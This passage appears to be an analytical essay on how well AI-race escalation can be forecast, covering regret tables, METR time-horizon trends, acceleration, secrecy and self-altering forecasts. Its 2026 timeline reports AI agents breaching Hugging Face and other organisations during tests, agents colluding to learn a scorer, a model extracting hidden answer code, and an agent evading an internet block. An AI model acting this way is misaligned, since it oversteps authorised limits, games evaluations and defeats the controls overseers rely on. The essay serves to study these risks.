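Ensembles, scenarios and exercises can help with a decision even if nobody trusts their probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations says its scenarios are for testing which policies hold up across a range of futures. The planner lists the futures and the available plans, works out how each plan does in each future, and looks for one that is never very bad. One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best plan for that future.

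The pacing deal between two AI firms is a small example, using the same round numbers as before. Suppose nobody knows whether racing carries a disaster risk of 2% or 20% a year, or whether the rival will keep its word. One firm has three options. It can race, in which case the rival races too. It can keep to the safe pace whatever happens. Or it can keep to the safe pace, pay for inspections, and start racing once inspectors catch the rival cheating, a year after the cheating begins.

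As before, a firm is worth 1/(0.20 + risk) years of current profits if both firms race and 4 years if both keep pace. A firm that keeps pace while the other cheats has flat profits and bears the disaster risk, so it is worth 1/(0.30 + risk) years. Under the third plan, the firm spends one year in that position and then races. The table leaves out the cost of inspections.

| Plan | Risk 2%, rival honest | Risk 2%, rival cheats | Risk 20%, rival honest | Risk 20%, rival cheats | Largest regret |
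|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Keep pace regardless | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Keep pace with inspections | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The inspected deal ties for best in one of the four futures and trails the best plan in the other three, but never by much. If the inspectors took three years to catch a cheat, its largest regret would be 0.9, still the smallest of the three plans. Its largest regret would remain the smallest at any inspection cost below about 0.9 years of current profits.

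The better choice depends on how the firm judges outcomes. A firm that cared only about the worst case would race, because racing never yields less than 2.5 and the inspected deal can yield 2.3. For a firm that cares about its average payoff, a rough probability can be enough to decide. If it is confident that the rival is honest, the inspected deal yields more than racing on average once the chance of the 20% risk is above about 27%. The forecaster then needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below that threshold, and an ensemble or a panel of experts might be enough for that.

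The choice of futures matters even more. In all four columns, a firm that falls a year behind a cheat stays in business. If a year's head start instead let the cheat shut the firm out for good, the inspected deal would yield only the first year's profits, its largest regret would rise to about 3.7, and racing would have the smallest regret of the three plans. A table used to weigh a pacing deal should therefore include that future. The Centre for Future Generations considered a similar factor, AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence, but left it out of its nine core parameters because it seemed likely to follow from superintelligence.

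## Do other sources of error limit AI escalation forecasts more than chaos does?

A forecast of AI escalation can fail for reasons unrelated to chaos. The forecaster may have the wrong growth rate, an accident may change what companies do, the most advanced models may be secret, and people may act differently because of the forecast. Over the next year or two, uncertain growth rates probably limit forecasts of AI capability more than chaos could. Accidents and people's reactions to them matter more for forecasts of whether companies and states keep racing.

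### One record, three growth rates

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and fitted exponential growth over three periods.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Time until a model reaches a month-long task |
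|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 13 times | 32 months |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 48 times | 21 months |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 300 times | 14 months |

The last column starts from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and counts a month's work as 167 hours.

The highest two-year forecast is 23 times the lowest, although the three fits share most of their data. The ratio between them grows almost fivefold every year. This is the compounding error of runaway growth, though it resembles sensitive dependence, and the forecaster can watch it develop. After six months, the horizon has grown by a factor of 1.9 in the slowest fit and 4.2 in the fastest. That difference is just about large enough to detect despite METR's measurement error, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

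These errors affect forecasts of dates less. The latest date in the table is only 2.2 times as far away as the earliest, and misestimating today's horizon by a factor of two shifts any date by one doubling time, or between three and six and a half months.

The choice of tasks also changes the growth rate. With METR's older set, the doubling time from 2023 onwards was 165 days instead of 131. In March, METR (2026) published a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, enough to shift a forecast date by about a month at the fastest growth rate. The correction also showed that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had become fragile. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut it from 12 hours to 9, even though this can only improve the model's record, because the fitted curve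 became steeper.

By June METR (2026) had reported another problem with the measurement. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress continued exponentially on some tasks, but models did worse at those that need judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. A forecaster therefore has to choose a kind of task as well as a period.

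### When progress speeds itself up

All three fits assume a constant growth rate, but AI may now be changing that rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its estimate that the capability index of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with significant uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

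If progress stays at 1.1 times its old pace, the next two years will bring 2.2 years' worth at that old pace. At 1.9 times, they will bring 3.8 years' worth, and if the pace starts at 1.9 times and doubles every year, they will bring about 8. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast things accelerate can dramatically change when they happen.

A simple equation shows how this differs from chaos. Suppose capability x feeds back on its own growth so strongly that

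dx/dt = r·x²

Starting from x = 1, the solution is x(t) = 1/(1 − rt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/r. No real quantity does this, so the equation can hold only for a while. With r = 0.5 a year, x becomes infinite after two years. Starting 1% higher brings that date forward by a week. Raising the feedback r by 20% brings it forward by four months, and x at 1.6 years is then 25 instead of 5. So a 1% error in the starting point hardly changes the date, while a 20% error in the feedback changes it a good deal and changes the level before then much more.

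Over the same two years, an error of one percentage point in Saperstein's most chaotic race grows to about four if budgets are set yearly, which is trivial compared with a factor of 23. If companies revised their effort every seven weeks, and cut it sharply whenever a rival pulled ahead, the same starting error would make the forecast useless in about eight months, and chaos would be the larger problem. The published AI race models don't behave this way, and nobody has shown that the companies do.

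### From the Hugging Face breach to the November releases

The second half of 2026 tested whether a single event can redirect the race. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April.

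Both companies then held back some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking skills and a several-week pause in riskier training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers logged on safety work rose 77% between January and September, much of it after the breach.

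OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, prompted by the breach, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that by the end of the month OpenAI had dropped the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) attributes this to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Astra's perfect score was a poor forecast of how the next version would behave.

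On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access, and the company paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

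Governments also acted. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

By November the pace had not visibly slowed. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, and METR's estimate that the pace had doubled covers a period that includes Amodei's appeal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the shelved version was due.

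### Sensitive dependence or an outside shock?

If the race were chaotic, the effect of the breach should have kept growing. Nobody can rerun 2026 without the breach, but the delays give some idea of how it affected capability. If capability doubles every 89 days, a two-week pause leaves it about 10% lower on any later date than it would have been, and a seven-week delay leaves it about 30% lower. These losses are small, and they did not grow during the autumn.

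The breach also probably mattered less than it seems, because similar incidents happened at both companies. Between mid-July and late September they disclosed three sets of incidents. Even if such disclosures came at random and half as often, about once every seven weeks, the chance of three months without one would be about 16%. A forecaster could hardly have predicted the date of the Hugging Face breach, but could have predicted that a similar incident would happen. The calculation is rough, since one company's disclosure may have prompted another's, and a forecaster in June would have had far fewer incidents to go on. Saperstein's comparison of 1914 with the Balkan wars of the 1990s applies here, because the condition of the system determined how large an effect a single incident could have.

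Richardson's equations track only the two sides' arms, so they can treat a breach only as an outside shock. But these incidents arose from the race itself, as companies tested more capable agents behind weak barriers. A model in which the probability of an incident rises with capability, as the risk of disaster does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describes them better, and randomness limits its forecasts.

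The politics of the race is harder to judge. In June there was neither an accord nor a US-China dialogue on AI incidents. If either grows into binding limits, a few days in July will have had a very large effect, but if both lapse, the year's events will seem to have had little lasting effect.

The people involved might still be a source of chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that parts of the human brain behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing large in less than a second, so no intelligence could predict some of what a person does. It also accepts that much human behaviour is predictable and that statistical forecasts often still work. So even if the race between the companies is not chaotic, it may have been impossible in principle to predict whether Amodei would publish his essay in September or November.

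### The models nobody outside can see

METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only released models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Anthropic finished three models between July and October and had released none of them by 5 November. If a company withholds a model for four months, the time horizon that outsiders see is too low by a factor of 1.5 at METR's slowest growth rate and 2.6 at its fastest.

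That error is modest and stays about the same size as long as the delay does. Secrecy distorts forecasts more when it hides a change in the growth rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument untenable.

Anthropic's public report suggested a smaller effect of AI on the company's research than its private analysis did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. The public version put the effect at less than a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, but a reader of the public version could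 reasonably have assumed 1.3. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's own report has the same limitation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Publishing the evidence might therefore both improve the forecast and speed up the race.

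By contrast, OpenAI published its internal measurements of perplexity, which show how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in late November. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the step but notes that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

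### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI escalation can change what it predicts, because its audience includes the people who will decide whether to escalate. If a warning about 2027 persuades companies to slow down, it will turn out wrong. Mowshowitz allows for this when he writes that collective action to limit the pace would lengthen his own timelines.

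A public forecast can still be right if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose someone announces a probability p of a serious AI incident next year, and companies take more care the higher p is, so that the true probability is

0.4 − 0.5p

Announcing a forecast of 40% lowers the true figure to 20%, which makes the forecast wrong, but a forecast of about 27% would come true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that the public's reaction has no sudden jumps. But the forecaster has to know how the public reacts to find it.

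A strong reaction can also make a series of forecasts unstable. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 − 1.5p, where p is the forecast, and each year's forecast repeats the previous year's true probability. If the first forecast is 30%, the true probabilities in successive years are 45%, 22.5%, 56% and 6%. A high forecast prompts so much caution that the next forecast is low, and a low forecast prompts carelessness that makes the next one high. The same kind of overreaction destabilised the race in Saperstein's map, where each side reacted to its rival instead of to a forecast.

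So far the warnings have changed what companies promise more than what they build. Amodei's essay produced public support and a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but METR's review ended on 29 October, less than seven weeks after the essay appeared, so it is weak evidence of any longer-term effect. Forecasts can also encourage a race, because some officials who read that a rival will have superintelligence within a year will want to get there first.

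The simplest remedy is to publish conditional forecasts, one assuming nobody slows down and another assuming the leading companies do. Later events could then test at least one of them, and a warning that worked wouldn't count as a mistake.

### How earlier forecasts have scored

*AI 2027*, a scenario of an AI race that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than had occurred by August. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, by the end of that month. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made roughly half the expected gain. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that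 rate, a development forecast for two years ahead would take about three.

The larger gap may be between tests and real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him in part. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. This suggests they succeed about half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, whereas METR's tests in the spring had put that length above 16 hours for the best models. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March,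 so the trend is steep by either measure.

Other forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found signs that the median member of its current expert panel is again substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

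These mistakes look like errors in a growth rate, because each forecaster was consistently too fast or consistently too slow. In a chaotic race, a good forecast would have followed events closely for a while and then missed in no consistent direction. Still, the corrections can be large. After METR's November report, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). A sceptic in the same article objects that the report is "missing too much". If a single partly redacted report can move the forecast date that far, the earlier estimate of the growth rate was not well supported.

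All of this concerns capability, and hardly any forecasts of escalation have been scored, so the nearest evidence comes from politics and war. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has graded political forecasts since the 1980s, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Accuracy declines more slowly for things that seldom change. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not which borders would move, and accuracy fell faster for borders.

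*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) explains why wars are difficult to forecast even a short time ahead. Past violence predicts further violence well, but it is little help in forecasting war in countries that have been at peace, where a warning would be most useful. The United States and China have no history of open conflict over AI, so forecasting one is this harder problem.

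Saperstein's most chaotic race, with yearly budgets and a starting error of one point, would reduce forecasts to chance in about five years, but an accumulation of unrelated shocks would produce a similar decline. Chaos doubles the error in a fixed time, whereas independent shocks double it only when the lead time quadruples. Telling them apart would require scores at many lead times for the same kind of question, and nobody has such a record for arms races, let alone for AI.

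### Does lasting uncertainty favour restraint?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the uncertainty could give states good reason to cooperate. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* he argues that states can't know which technical approaches will succeed, what their rivals have developed or stolen, or whether a lead in AI would bring victory in a war. Even with more intelligence and investment, no state can be confident of winning. The broad long-run effects of advanced AI are easier to foresee, and include much greater productive capacity and better tools for verifying agreements, so states can expect large gains from cooperation.

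In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, if one of two equally capable states races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning falls as technological uncertainty σ rises. It is 82% when σ is 0.1, 68% when σ is 0.2 and 57% when σ is 0.5. A state therefore gains less by racing when the outcome depends more on luck, but racing carries the same risk of catastrophe.

Uncertainty about what a rival is doing discourages restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm is more tempted to break a pacing deal the longer it can hide its progress. A state that can't tell whether its rival has paused may also race as a precaution, especially if it believes the winner takes everything. Drexler recognises the danger of misreading a rival, and one of his main proposals is verification that confirms what a system can and can't do without revealing how it works. Such verification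 would reduce the uncertainty that encourages cheating but leave most of the uncertainty about who would win.

His argument also gives a reason to be wary of better forecasts. If it became clear which side would win, the other might see defeat as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. He mentions a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which could destroy the electronics in data centres across hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A side that wrongly believed it was losing might do the same, so a confident forecast could be dangerous whether or not it was correct.
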